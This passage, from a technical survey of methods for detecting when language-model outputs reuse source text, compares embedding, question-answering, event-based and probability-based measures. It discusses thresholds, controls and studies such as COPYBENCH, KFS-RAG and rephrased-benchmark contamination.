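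|---|---|---|
| "the the" | 0.868 | 95.3% |
| "the" | 0.826 | 96.5% |
| "In the eye the" | 0.814 | 96.4% |
| "I don't know" | 0.800 | 99.7% |

The word error rate is the number of word changes needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. An earlier paper reported a BERTScore of about 0.84 for text decoded from real recordings, which is lower than the score for "the the". Rescaling would only partly help. With a baseline of 0.80, "I don't know" would score zero, but "the the" would still score 0.34.

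One reason for high chance levels is that a model's embeddings can crowd into a narrow part of the space. The toy embeddings (4, 3) and (3, 4) have a cosine of 0.96, but they are the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) with (3, 3) added to each. If a model adds the same large vector to every text's embedding, all texts appear similar until that vector is subtracted, which in this example lowers the cosine to 0.

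Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested when a related kind of crowding matters. The study compared cosine with eighteen other simple scores on nineteen embedding models, using sentence pairs with known similarity labels. Ten of the models spread their variation across many dimensions, and on these the best alternative improved the rank correlation with the labels by only 0.001 on average. The other nine concentrated their variation in a few dimensions, and on these the best alternatives improved the correlation by 0.055. Removing the dominant directions restored most of cosine's performance on these nine models. Most embedders trained for comparing sentences were in the well-spread group, but E5-Mistral was an exception.

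A more basic objection to cosine is that its value can be arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed this for some simple models in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* Suppose a film service represents two films as (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a viewer as (2, 1). The predicted ratings are the dot products, 3 and 1, and the films have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first number in each film's embedding by three and dividing the viewer's first number by three leaves the ratings unchanged but raises the cosine between the films to 0.8. Dividing the films' first number by three and multiplying the viewer's by three also leaves the ratings unchanged, but the cosine becomes −0.8.

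This freedom arises only when training optimizes dot products without fixing the scale of each dimension. Steck and colleagues proved this for linear models and expect deep networks to have similar or even larger problems. They suggest training with cosine directly, as developers of sentence embedders often do. Parupudi's results support this remedy but also show that it doesn't always prevent crowding.

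*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) proposes replacing cosine with recos, which gives a perfect score whenever two embeddings rank their dimensions in the same order. Recos matched human similarity ratings better than cosine across eleven embedding models. But Ai and Parupudi both judged scores by their agreement with similarity labels, so neither result provides a threshold for detecting reuse. Even a better measure of similarity would give a high score to two independent articles on the same topic.

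### Copies that embedding scores miss

Every embedding model limits the length of its input, and software often cuts off the rest without warning. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a limit of 256 tokens, which truncated 229 of their 2,576 questions. That limit is usually about 190 words of English prose. If a model writes a 1,000-word article and copies a paragraph in the second half, that paragraph has no effect on the score. The same happens if the copied passage comes from late in a long source.

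Newer embedders avoid much of this. *SMCLM* (Perełkiewicz, Dadas and Poświata, 2025) lists several that can process whole chapters or documents. But longer inputs make averaging a bigger problem, because one copied paragraph contributes only a small part of the embedding.

As a simplified example, suppose an output has 1,000 tokens, of which 50 are an exact copy of the source, and its embedding is the average of its token embeddings. Suppose the average for the other 950 tokens has a cosine of 0.20 with the source and the same length as the average for the copied tokens. The copied passage then raises the cosine only from 0.20 to 0.25. If half of the output were copied, the cosine would be 0.77. Real embedders are more complicated, since each token's embedding depends on its context, but the increase from a single copied paragraph can easily be smaller than the normal variation between texts.

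This affects BERTScore recall less, because each source token needs only one good match in the output. But a longer output contains more tokens that could match by chance, so the recall of unrelated text tends to rise with length, as it does with ROUGE.

The remedy is the sliding window described for ROUGE, with the controls scored over the same windows. A long source needs to be split up too.

### Setting a threshold

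A threshold that works for one embedding model may be useless for another. A cosine of 0.6 could be well above the typical similarity between unrelated texts for a model with well-spread embeddings, but below it for a model whose embeddings are crowded together. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) notes that many sentence embedders don't give unrelated texts a similarity of zero, and its method excludes those that fail a check for this.

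Even with the same model, thresholds don't carry over between kinds of text. In the medical study, MiniLM's average chance score was 0.209 for questions and 0.100 for short answers, so a cosine of 0.25 would be slightly above average for an unrelated question but two and a half times the average for an unrelated answer.

The choice of controls matters just as much. If Nananukul and Kejriwal had set a threshold of 0.35 because random questions averaged 0.209, the average rejected reconstruction would have exceeded it. Controls for copy detection should be unrelated to the source in origin but about the same topic. A researcher could calibrate a threshold as follows:

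1. Fix the embedding model, the input limit, the window length and any rescaling before looking at the suspected outputs.
2. Collect texts on the same topic as the source, of the same type and length, whose authors can't have used it. For a news article, these could be reports of the same event that appeared earlier. For outputs, they could come from a model trained before the source was published, without the source in the prompt.
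3. Score every control against the source in exactly the same way as the suspected outputs.
4. Choose a false-positive rate and take the threshold from the ranked control scores, as with any other score.
5. Write or generate several paraphrases of the source, score them too, and report how many exceed the threshold.

The fifth step shows how to interpret a low score. If only four in ten known paraphrases score above the threshold, a score below it is weak evidence that the output is original.

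A separate threshold for each source is better than one for a whole collection. In the medical study, accepted reconstructions scored 0.140 higher on average than rejected ones, but the difference was only 0.085 among different models' attempts at the same question. Some questions evidently produce higher scores regardless of the quality of the attempt. A source full of standard phrases and familiar ideas would also raise scores, so a shared threshold would flag too many independently written texts on the same subject.

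Using several embedding models can reduce dependence on any one of them. For a separate measure that compared definitions, Casanova and colleagues averaged cosines from six embedders and found that they agreed closely, with pairwise correlations above 0.88. But a high correlation doesn't mean that two models use the same scale. If one model scored every pair 0.3 higher than another, their correlation would be 1, but a threshold of 0.6 for the first would correspond to 0.3 for the second. Converting each model's score into a rank among the controls before averaging is safer, because a text that outscores 190 of 199 controls has the same rank whatever scale the model uses.

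## Question answering and event checks: comparing content

Two articles about the same trial can get a high embedding similarity score even if one reports a conviction and the other an acquittal. A question-answering (QA) measure compares specific facts, such as the verdict. Software writes questions from the source, a model tries to answer them from the output, and the score is the share of answers that agree with the source.

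### From questions to a score

This approach also comes from summary grading. Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, presented QAEval, which compares a machine's summary with a human one. For copy detection, the source takes the place of the human summary and the output takes the place of the machine's. The calculation then has five steps:

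1. Pick phrases in the source that could serve as answers. QAEval uses short noun phrases, such as "the old keeper".
2. For each phrase, have a model write a question that the phrase answers.
3. Give a second model the question and the output, but not the source. It returns a phrase from the output, or nothing if it finds no answer there.
4. Compare this answer with the phrase from step 1.
5. Average the results over all N questions:

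QA score = (1/N) Σ match(source's answer, output's answer)

QAEval has two versions of step 4. Exact matching gives 1 if the answers are the same, ignoring words like "the" and "a", and 0 otherwise. The more lenient version gives the F1 score for word overlap between the two answers, so "old keeper" and "old sailor" would score 0.5.

The questions can also come from the output. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) does this in QAGS, a score for detecting made-up facts. A model answers each question once from the summary and once from the article, and the score measures how well the answers agree. Questions from the source measure something like recall, and questions from the output measure something like precision. If a 1,000-word output contains a paraphrase of a 50-word source, a model can use the output to answer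 most questions about the source, but it can use the source to answer few questions about the output.

Recent versions use a large language model for every step. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write six to twelve questions about a document and rank them by importance. Its coverage score is the share of these questions answerable from a summary.

### Four questions about the lighthouse

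The answers from the lighthouse sentences might look like this:

| Question | Source | Light edit | Paraphrase | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who climbed the tower? | the old keeper | the old keeper | the aged lighthouse man | none |
| When? | dusk | night | nightfall | none |
| What did the keeper light? | the lamp | the lamp | the light | none |
| For whom? | the ships | the boats | vessels | none |
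| Exact matches | | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The paraphrase answers all four questions correctly, but exact matching gives it zero, the same as the unrelated sentence about the sailor. Word F1 also gives it zero, because none of its answers shares a content word with the source's. If a person compares the answers by meaning, the paraphrase gets four out of four and the sailor sentence still gets zero, which separates the two sentences where ROUGE and BLEU couldn't.

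However, the result depends on the questions. QAEval would probably also generate a question about what the keeper climbed, and the paraphrase doesn't mention a tower. A conservative answering model might even return no answer to the first question, because the paraphrase only says that the man "went up".

The coverage score of Nguyen and colleagues has a different weakness. It counts the questions that a summary can answer but doesn't check whether the answers agree with the document. "The old keeper climbed the tower at dawn and lit a cigar for the harbourmaster" gets full coverage because it answers all four questions, although only one answer is right. Nguyen and colleagues check agreement with a separate consistency score, which copy detection would also need.

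### Strict and lax answer matching

Strict matching rejects many correct answers. Deutsch and colleagues checked QAEval's answers by hand on a set of news summaries from 2008, looking only at questions that the summary answered and the model attempted. Exact matching accepted 30.5% of the answers, while a person accepted 84.3%. In one case, the expected answer was "The February assassination" and the model's was "The killing of Lebanon's former PM Rafiq Hariri", which refers to the same event.

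Two correct answers can also differ in their level of detail. When asked where archaeologists had found some mummified birds, the model behind QAGS answered "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary. Wang and colleagues inspected 400 questions and found that in 8% of cases both answers were right but had too few words in common to match. More often, in 32.5% of cases, the model answered the question wrongly from the article.

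Nguyen and colleagues got worse results when they compared the answers' embeddings instead of their words. On one collection of news summaries, their consistency score had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings when it used exact or partial matches, and 0.33 when it used cosine similarity. This result may not hold for paraphrases, because news summaries often keep the article's own words, which favours word matching. But embeddings also tend to treat "dusk" and "dawn" as similar, so a lax matcher could accept a wrong answer.

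A language model can judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and this is probably the best option for paraphrases. The researcher should first test the judge on pairs of answers with known labels, including near misses such as "dusk" and "dawn".

Errors matter more in copy detection than in the task QAEval was built for, because a copy detector has to judge individual outputs. When Deutsch and colleagues averaged each summarisation system's scores over thousands of questions, the exact-match version of QAEval had a correlation of 0.93 with human ratings, compared with 0.83 for ROUGE-2. For individual summaries, with about 110 questions each, its correlation was only 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ROUGE-2. Stronger models should help, since the correlation for individual summaries rose from 0.31 to 0.58 on a small sample when people did both the answering and the matching.

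### Questions that miss what the model took

A QA-based measure can only find reuse of content that its questions cover. Deutsch and colleagues checked three ways of choosing answers against facts that experts had marked in the same summaries. Questions about named people, places and organisations covered 57% of the facts, and questions about all short noun phrases covered 91%. Even the noun-phrase questions missed some details inside the answers. For example, if a Turkish novelist is arrested in the source, there is a question about who was arrested but none about the novelist's nationality.

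The 91% applies to short summaries, with about 29 questions each. Longer sources are harder to cover. Some of the documents that Nguyen and colleagues tested run to 27,000 words, and twelve questions on the main points would probably miss a copied paragraph about a minor one. Writing questions for each paragraph avoids this, and shows which paragraphs' questions can be answered from the output.

More questions also make the score less coarse. With twelve questions, each answer moves the score by about eight percentage points. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between QAGS and human ratings rose from 0.42 with five questions to 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50.

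Questions about separate facts barely test whether an output copies the way the source arranges them. If a model kept an essay's line of argument but replaced all its examples, the new essay would contain answers to few questions about the old one, although a teacher would probably recognise the argument.

### Answering models that already know the source

The answering model should rely on the output alone, but it may have been trained on the source and answer from memory. For the recall test in *COPYBENCH*, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 589 questions from passages of 16 novels, then asked models to answer them without the text. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama 3 70B had an average word F1 of 40.0 and GPT-4 Turbo had 41.9. Asked which spell Hermione uses to open a locked door, Llama answered "alohomora", as in the book. If a researcher used the same model to check a suspicious story for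 *Harry Potter* material, it might give that answer even if the story contained no spells.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a similar bias in tests of AI agents that search the web. A model may have learned the facts a question asks for during training, so it may answer correctly without finding anything. Checking whether the test questions appear in the training data doesn't reveal this, because the model could have learned the facts from other texts.

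Nguyen and colleagues tell the answering model to use only what the summary explicitly states, and to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if that isn't enough to answer. This helps only if the model follows the instruction. A researcher can check by asking the same questions without the text. Any correct answer must come from memory, a lucky guess or a clue in the question. The researcher can drop the questions that the model answers correctly without the text, or use its score without the text as the baseline.

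### Keeping the facts and removing the wording

Schuhmann, Rabby and colleagues (2025) used this kind of baseline in *Project Alexandria* to test whether a program could separate the facts in a scientific paper from their wording. They want to make paywalled research available without reproducing the text. Their program splits a paper into paragraphs and has a language model turn each one into a "Knowledge Unit", a structured record of the things the paragraph mentions, their properties and the relations between them. The prompt tells the model to avoid the original wording.

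They then had Gemini 1.5 Pro write multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts in each of four fields. Other models answered the questions with no text, with only the Knowledge Units, and with the original abstract. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave these results:

| Answers correct, in % | No text | Knowledge Units | Original abstract | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 42.3 | 93.4 | 97.2 | 93% |
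| Computer science | 58.6 | 93.6 | 97.3 | 91% |
| Mathematics | 52.3 | 91.8 | 94.7 | 93% |
| Physics | 34.2 | 93.0 | 95.3 | 96% |

The last column corrects for what the model could answer without the text:

share kept = (K − N) / (T − N)

Here N, K and T are the three accuracies, from left to right. For physics, the share is 58.8/61.1, or 96%. The correction matters most in computer science, where the share is 91% but dividing 93.6 by 97.3 would give 96%.

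Full papers lost more. With the same model, the Knowledge Units kept 83% of the gain for physics papers and 74% for medical ones. Schuhmann and colleagues also acknowledge that proofs, tables and complicated procedures don't convert well.

The Knowledge Units kept very little of the abstracts' wording. The average Jaccard similarity between the 5-grams of an abstract and its Knowledge Unit was 0.009, and only 0.023 for the most similar 5% of pairs. An open-source plagiarism checker gave an average score of 2.7%, far below the 20% that its documentation treats as negligible.

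The format probably explains some of this, since a list of properties breaks up sentences that might otherwise match. Schuhmann and colleagues therefore had a model reconstruct each abstract from its Knowledge Unit. The 5-gram similarity rose to 0.022, still very low. It reached 0.142 when a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had made the Knowledge Units, so the choice of model affects how much of the original wording is kept.

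The embeddings of an abstract and its Knowledge Unit had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for an unrelated abstract from the same field. But randomly shuffling an abstract's words gave 0.89, so the 0.82 doesn't show that the facts survived. The question-answering test is much better evidence that they did.

Each Knowledge Unit clearly reuses its source, since a program made it from a particular paragraph. But it reuses information, and copyright law generally does not protect facts. The original researchers could still fairly object if someone published their findings without credit. Schuhmann and colleagues expect this objection and suggest attaching each paper's DOI, its permanent identifier, to the extracted facts.

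The origin of every Knowledge Unit is known in this case, so no detector is needed. If a unit's origin were unknown, a high QA score would show that it contained the paper's findings, but those findings could also have come from a review article, a press release or another paper by the same team.

### Independent accounts of the same events

Shared facts are the main source of false positives for QA-based measures. Suppose two reporters attend the same council meeting and write separate stories. Both give the date, the proposal, the result of the vote and the mayor's reaction, so nearly every question about one story can be answered from the other. The QA score would be high because the stories contain the same information, and better questions or a better answering model would only raise it. An embedding score would also be high because the stories share a topic.

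*Anchored Decoding* (2026), which presents a method for reducing copying while a model generates text, does not test for shared events in news because the events, people and timelines are factual. That makes sense if the concern is copyright, but a newspaper that suspects a chatbot of rewriting its exclusive stories would still want such a test.

As with embedding scores, the best control is a set of reports of the same event by people who can't have used the source. If those reports contain the answers to 80% of the questions on average, an output that contains the answers to 85% is weak evidence of reuse.

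The answers to unusual questions can be more informative than the total score. A researcher could weight each question by −log(share of independent accounts that answer it correctly), much as BERTScore can give rare words more weight. Suppose 19 of 20 independent reports state the result of the vote, but only one mentions that the mayor was holding a fishing rod. The weights are about 0.05 and 3.0, so an output gets about 60 times as much credit for mentioning the rod as for stating the result. The weight is undefined if no independent report answers the question, so the researcher would add a small constant to the counts.

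An error in the source is especially useful evidence. If the newspaper reported a vote as 7 to 5 when it was really 8 to 4, an output that also gives 7 to 5 probably depends on the newspaper, though perhaps indirectly, since other outlets could have repeated the mistake.

### Events and characters in *COPYBENCH*

Fiction writers invent the facts in their stories, so a model that reproduces many of them is unlikely to have arrived at them independently. The non-literal test in *COPYBENCH* relies on this. Chen and colleagues collected human-written plot summaries of 118 novels from the CliffsNotes study guides. GPT-4 turned each summary into a list of up to 20 events and a list of, on average, nine characters.

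The models then had to write an original story from an opening based on one of the novel's first events. A smaller model, Google's Flan-T5-XL, checked each story for each event, 128 tokens at a time. The program searched for characters by name, leaving out any that the prompt had supplied. A story counted as copying if it contained more than five of the events or more than three of the characters.

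In the test for literal copying, the models continued a 200-word passage from one of 16 novels. A program compared each continuation with the book's next 50 words, and a ROUGE-L score above 0.8 counted as literal copying.

Human readers checked the event and character tests on 82 stories. For events, precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.87, which gives an F1 of 0.76. According to the readers, about a third of the events that the software reported were absent from the stories. For characters, Chen and colleagues give an F1 of 0.96 in their text, but the precision of 0.93 and recall of 0.95 in their detailed results give 0.94. The 0.96 is the accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right.

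The checked sample also contained about ten stories for each possible number of events, while most stories in the full test contained few or none. Real events are rarer in the full test, so precision there is probably lower than 0.68.

An example based on *To Kill a Mockingbird* shows a problem with the thresholds. In the opening, the lawyer Atticus Finch defends Tom Robinson, a black man accused of rape. In the model's story, the town turns on Atticus, the all-white jury convicts Tom, and Tom dies while trying to escape from prison. Most readers would recognise the novel's plot, but the program found only four events, and no characters because the prompt had already named the main ones, so the story passed both tests as original. One of the four events, Atticus agreeing to defend Tom, was also in the opening, so at most three are evidence that the model recalled the book.

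The main results, from 2024, concern models that newer ones have long since replaced, but they show how differently the tests can respond:

| Share of outputs that count as copying | Literal | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |

The smaller model almost never reproduced the wording of a novel, but did reproduce events and characters. MemFree, a text generation method that rejects any word that would complete an n-gram from a protected book, removed most of the literal copying but had almost no effect on the copying of events and characters. A developer who measured only ROUGE-L would therefore wrongly conclude that MemFree had nearly solved the problem. ROUGE-L alone would also show an improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, because literal copying fell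 from 2.0% to 0.4%, but would miss that event copying rose from 1.5% to 3.4% and character copying from 1.4% to 4.5%.

CliffsNotes covers famous books, so the models' training data probably included all 118 novels in some form, and the results include no direct measure of chance matches. Llama 2 7B, one of the weakest models, provides a rough estimate. Only 0.2% of the stories it wrote from the same prompts counted as event copying, so chance matches of more than five events seem to be rare. However, a weak model may also write simpler stories with fewer events that could match. A better control would be to run the test on novels published after the models were trained.

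Chen and colleagues treat a high score on their recall test as a sign of usefulness, not of copying. Llama 3 scored 18.6 at 8B and 40.0 at 70B, and MemFree left the 70B model's score unchanged. Using question answering to measure usefulness is compatible with using it to detect copying, because the two uses test different things. Answering a reader's question about a novel helps the reader, while putting the same facts into a supposedly original story is a kind of reuse. A QA score should therefore be reported with a description of what the model was asked to write.

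### Comparing whole plots

Event lists miss a plot that a model has moved to a new setting with new characters. Researchers can also compare the shapes of two stories, but people often disagree about whether they match. Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, collected 1,039 sets of three short plot summaries and had annotators choose which of two stories was more like the third. The annotators' agreement was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

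The organisers made the cases hard by removing every set on which two language models agreed. The best of 44 entries chose the same story as the annotators 78% of the time, about as often as the organisers estimate a single annotator would. A simple measure of word overlap scored 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best entry that compared embeddings scored 72%.

These figures measure agreement about similarity, which is not the same as reuse. In an example from the annotators' instructions, Anna loses a purse and Dan finds and returns it. The better match is a story in which Alex loses a ring while swimming and Karen finds it with a magnet and returns it. Many writers could come up with that plot independently. The organisers wanted annotators to look past names, objects and settings, but these details are the most useful for detecting reuse, because two writers are much less likely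 to choose the same ones by accident.

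## Rewritten text: when the score falls and the reuse remains

Developers who try to stop a model from copying usually report success as a fall in a similarity score. The score can fall because the copying stopped, but also because the model now rewords or translates the source, or because it has become worse at writing in general. *COPYBENCH* found that MemFree removed most literal copying but left the copying of events and characters unchanged.

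### Steering a model away from exact copies

Steering changes a model's internal activations while it writes, without changing its weights. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, used it to suppress memorised text. They compared the model's word probabilities with those of a reference model that had seen the text less often. If the training data contained "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models would give "is" a high probability, but only the model that had memorised the sentence would do the same for the digits. From positions like those of the digits, they identified the activation pattern that goes with memorised text. During generation, they corrected the activations only where that pattern was strong.

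They tested several strengths of correction on Pythia-2.8B, an open model. For each strength, they counted the outputs that reproduced the original exactly, and those that were not exact copies but whose MiniLM embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original's.

| Steering strength | Exact copies | Not exact, cosine above 0.8 | Total | Average 4-gram precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
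| None | 53.5% | 30.7% | 84.2% | 0.811 |
| 1 | 24.8% | 35.6% | 60.4% | 0.545 |
| 3 | 14.1% | 29.9% | 44.0% | 0.425 |
| 30 | 4.6% | 19.8% | 24.4% | 0.256 |

With weak steering, exact copying fell by more than half, while the share of similar but inexact outputs rose. At the highest strength, exact copying fell 91%, but exact and similar outputs combined fell only 71%. Reporting only the drop in exact copying would therefore overstate the improvement.

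Under weak steering, at strength 1, many of the outputs that are not exact copies are probably near-verbatim copies with a few words changed, rather than paraphrases. An exact copy has a 4-gram precision of 1, so the other outputs must average (0.545 − 0.248)/(1 − 0.248), or about 0.39, whereas the lighthouse paraphrase scores zero. A measure that tolerates small edits would have caught these near-verbatim copies.

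In one pair of outputs, a model without steering continued a notice about a closed web forum by explaining how to open a new account "(if necessary)" and where to email for support. With steering, it dropped the parenthetical and replaced the support sentence, but the first thirteen words were the same. An exact-match test that used the first version as the original would count the second as a success.

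Zhang, Shang and Li caution that a high cosine similarity doesn't prove that information leaked from the training data, because legitimate similarity can also produce one. Running the test on passages from outside the training data would show how many outputs pass 0.8 without a leak.

In a separate test, they also measured ROUGE-L and counted approximate copies, using a lower similarity threshold of 0.5:

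| | Exact copies | Approximate copies only | Average ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMem, before steering | 24.0% | 76.0% | 0.966 |
| TinyMem, after | 0% | 3.6% | 0.375 |
| Pythia-2.8B, before | 46.1% | 42.2% | 0.853 |
| Pythia-2.8B, after | 8.9% | 34.1% | 0.474 |

On TinyMem, a benchmark of models built for memorisation research, average ROUGE-L was still 0.375 after steering, when almost no outputs counted as copies. If Pythia's average would also be about 0.375 with almost no copying, its actual 0.474 is only about 0.1 higher, although 43% of its outputs still counted as exact or approximate copies. An average can stay low when a large group of copies is mixed with many unrelated outputs, so a claim of reduced copying should include the share of outputs above a threshold as well as the average.

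Exact matching can also miss a real improvement. In another test, the model had eight attempts at each of 145 training passages and reproduced none of them exactly, with or without steering. But steering reduced the share of passages for which at least half the tokens overlapped from 54.5% to zero. With 145 passages, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%.

### When the model gets worse

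A model that writes badly will score low against any source. Zhang, Shang and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical texts until it reproduced 91.3% of the tested passages, and strong steering cut this to 2.7%. But perplexity on control documents rose from 1.09 to 20.9. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step, so this is severe damage. A gentler version, which acted only when the memorisation signal lasted for two consecutive tokens, limited perplexity to 1.77 but left 60% of the passages reproducible.

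Steering also leaves the memorised text in the weights, and anyone who can switch it off can get the copies back.

### Rewriting the source before the model uses it

Some companies connect a chatbot to a private database and worry that users will get it to reveal the stored documents. One defence is to rewrite the retrieved documents before the model receives them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *KFS-RAG*, tested several defences by trying to extract passages of Wikipedia text, then compared the outputs with the originals:

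| Defence | ROUGE-L | Embedding cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.913 | 0.916 |
| Paraphrase the documents | 0.397 | 0.713 |
| Write a new passage from extracted facts (SAGE) | 0.257 | 0.792 |
| Supply only facts relevant to the question (KFS-RAG) | 0.238 | 0.714 |
| Tell the model to ignore or refuse such requests | 0.234 | 0.521 |
| Answer only with keywords | 0.047 | 0.420 |

SAGE appears to reveal less than paraphrasing when measured by ROUGE-L, but more when measured by cosine similarity. The same reversal occurred on a set of questions that require facts from several documents, but not on medical dialogues.

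ROUGE-L also gives almost the same score to the model instructed to refuse and the model that restates facts from the documents. Their cosine similarities differ more, at 0.521 and 0.714 respectively. A company using only word overlap could not tell whether its chatbot was withholding the documents or summarising them.

The cosine scores need a baseline, because even a keyword scores 0.420. With the keyword scores as a rough floor, SAGE kept 75% of the undefended system's margin above that floor by cosine, but only 24% by ROUGE-L. The floor for unrelated text is probably lower, because the keywords come from the documents themselves.

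In one example, a SAGE rewrite of a passage about the James Webb Space Telescope keeps the details of the telescope's 18 gold-plated beryllium mirror segments and its position, but the longest run of text it shares with the original is "1.5 million kilometers from Earth". A similarity score based on character edits, where 1 means identical, gives the pair only 0.32. The rewrite omits the company that made the devices for adjusting the mirror. A question-answering measure would detect both the reused facts about the mirror and the missing company.

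### Rephrased exam questions

Researchers had already encountered the problem of reworded copies in training data. A model trained on a benchmark's questions can score misleadingly high, so developers search the training data for those questions. OpenAI's GPT-3 team looked for shared runs of 13 words, and its GPT-4 team for shared runs of 50 characters.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, tested whether rewording could defeat overlap checks. A strong language model reworded each question and tried again if an overlap check still found a match. They then trained Llama 2 13B on the reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Its accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, so the rewordings preserved what a model needs to learn the answers. Training on Chinese translations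 instead raised it to 80.9%.

To compare detection methods, Yang and colleagues used 200 pairs of questions, of which 100 were a question and its reworded version and 100 were random pairs. They repeated this for three subjects and for Chinese translations, and used a cosine threshold of 0.5 for the embeddings. The F1 scores were:

| Method | Algebra, reworded | Sociology, reworded | US history, reworded | Algebra, Chinese | Sociology, Chinese | US history, Chinese |
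|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-gram | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniLM embeddings | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.179 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 | 0.939 | 1 | 0.985 |
| Embedding search, then a language model | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.980 |

The zeros for shared 10-grams occur largely because the rewording procedure rejected versions that an overlap check could catch. They show that such a check is easy to evade, but not how often ordinary rewording would evade it.

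MiniLM embeddings caught most of the English rewordings in all three subjects, but the best threshold varied by subject. According to Yang and colleagues, a threshold of 0.8 might suit algebra but would miss rewordings in sociology, while 0.4 would wrongly flag many algebra questions.

The overlap check also flagged questions that were not copies. Two different problems about mathematical groups matched because both had the answer choices "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". On exact copies of algebra questions, the check had an F1 of 0.926. If it found all 100 copies, it must also have flagged 16 of the 100 random pairs.

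The most reliable method used embeddings to find the most similar training items for each test question and then had GPT-4 judge each pair. Its lowest F1 in the table was 0.94. Yang and colleagues applied it to the MATH benchmark and flagged 79 test questions as rewordings of training questions. One pair was "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" Two teachers could easily have written these questions independently, which would matter in a plagiarism case but doesn't matter for a benchmark, because practice on either question helps with both.

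### Translation

Translation removes even more of the shared wording. A French version of the lighthouse sentence might be "Le vieux gardien monta à la tour au crépuscule et alluma la lampe pour les navires." It shares no words with the English sentence, so every ROUGE and BLEU score is zero before smoothing. The longest run of letters the two sentences share is "lamp".

Embeddings can match a translation to its original if their training covered both languages. In the test by Yang and colleagues, MiniLM missed nearly all the Chinese translations, and its F1 of 0.020 for sociology corresponds to finding about one pair in 100. The multilingual model had an F1 of at least 0.939 in every subject. But it scored only 0.111 on the English rewordings of US history questions, finding at most 11 of 100. The result shows that a threshold that works for translation can fail on paraphrase in the original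 language, though the model might have found more of the rewordings at a different threshold.

Translating code into another programming language poses a similar problem. When Yang and colleagues reworded solutions to coding problems in Python, MiniLM had an F1 of 0.938. When they translated the solutions into C, its F1 fell to 0.774, and the F1 of embeddings from the coding model CodeLlama fell from 0.903 to 0.438.

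Studies that cover several languages may not measure translation. In *Beyond English*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, all now old, for song lyrics in English, French, Chinese and Korean. They compared each answer with the original in the same language, using ROUGE-L and the longest common run, and did not study translations.

Like translations, invented lyrics get low scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused all requests in English for Korean lyrics but only 28% of those in Chinese, yet its average ROUGE-L was nearly the same, at 0.09 for English and 0.10 for Chinese. The model was evidently making up most of the lyrics. A score of about 0.1 can therefore come from a refusal, an invention or a full translation, and researchers need another measure to distinguish them.

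One option is to translate the output back into the source's language and compare the wording. This should recover some matches, but the result also depends on the translator's choice of words, so controls need to go through the same translation. A question-answering measure with a multilingual answering model avoids translation and compares the facts directly.

### Testing memory without scoring an output

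Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested memory through a model's probabilities instead of its outputs. They trained language models themselves and inserted chosen texts into the training data between one and 256 times. For paraphrases, the test works as follows:

1. Take two sentences that have the same meaning but different wording, such as two versions of a sentence from a news story.
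2. Pick one at random and insert it into the training data. Leave the other out.
3. After training, calculate the probability that the model gives to each sentence.
4. Count the pair as correct if the inserted sentence has the higher probability.

A model with no memory of the wording would be right about half the time, because the sentence left out of each pair was chosen at random. That sentence is the control for its partner. One correct pair could easily be luck, but over 1,000 pairs the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 55% would be strong evidence of memory.

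Wei, Godbole and colleagues found a preference for the inserted sentence with as few as four copies in the training data. An embedding score would barely reflect this memory of a particular wording, since the inserted sentence and its alternative have the same content.

Output tests were less sensitive than probability tests. An 8-billion-parameter model gave Wikipedia passages inserted four times into its training data significantly higher probability than passages it hadn't seen. But when it was asked to continue a passage exactly for 100 tokens, there was no significant difference until the passages had been inserted 16 times.

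The same team trained models on many different paraphrases of a text instead of repeated copies, so a verbatim test has no single wording to detect. For biographies of fictional people, the 8-billion-parameter model could pick out a missing personal detail 89% of the time when given the rest of the biography, compared with 100% for a model trained on exact copies. Models trained on reworded MMLU questions, however, did no better than chance on the originals.

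This seems to conflict with the large gains Yang and colleagues found, but the training was very different. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the reworded test for 16 passes, whereas Wei, Godbole and colleagues scattered the rewordings through 100 billion tokens of general text. Reworded questions that a filter misses are therefore probably a greater danger in a small fine-tuning set than in a large pretraining set, though two studies are not enough to settle it.

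Like other tests based on probabilities, the paraphrase test is rarely possible with commercial models. It also needs a record of which version was in the training data.

### Reporting a reduction in copying

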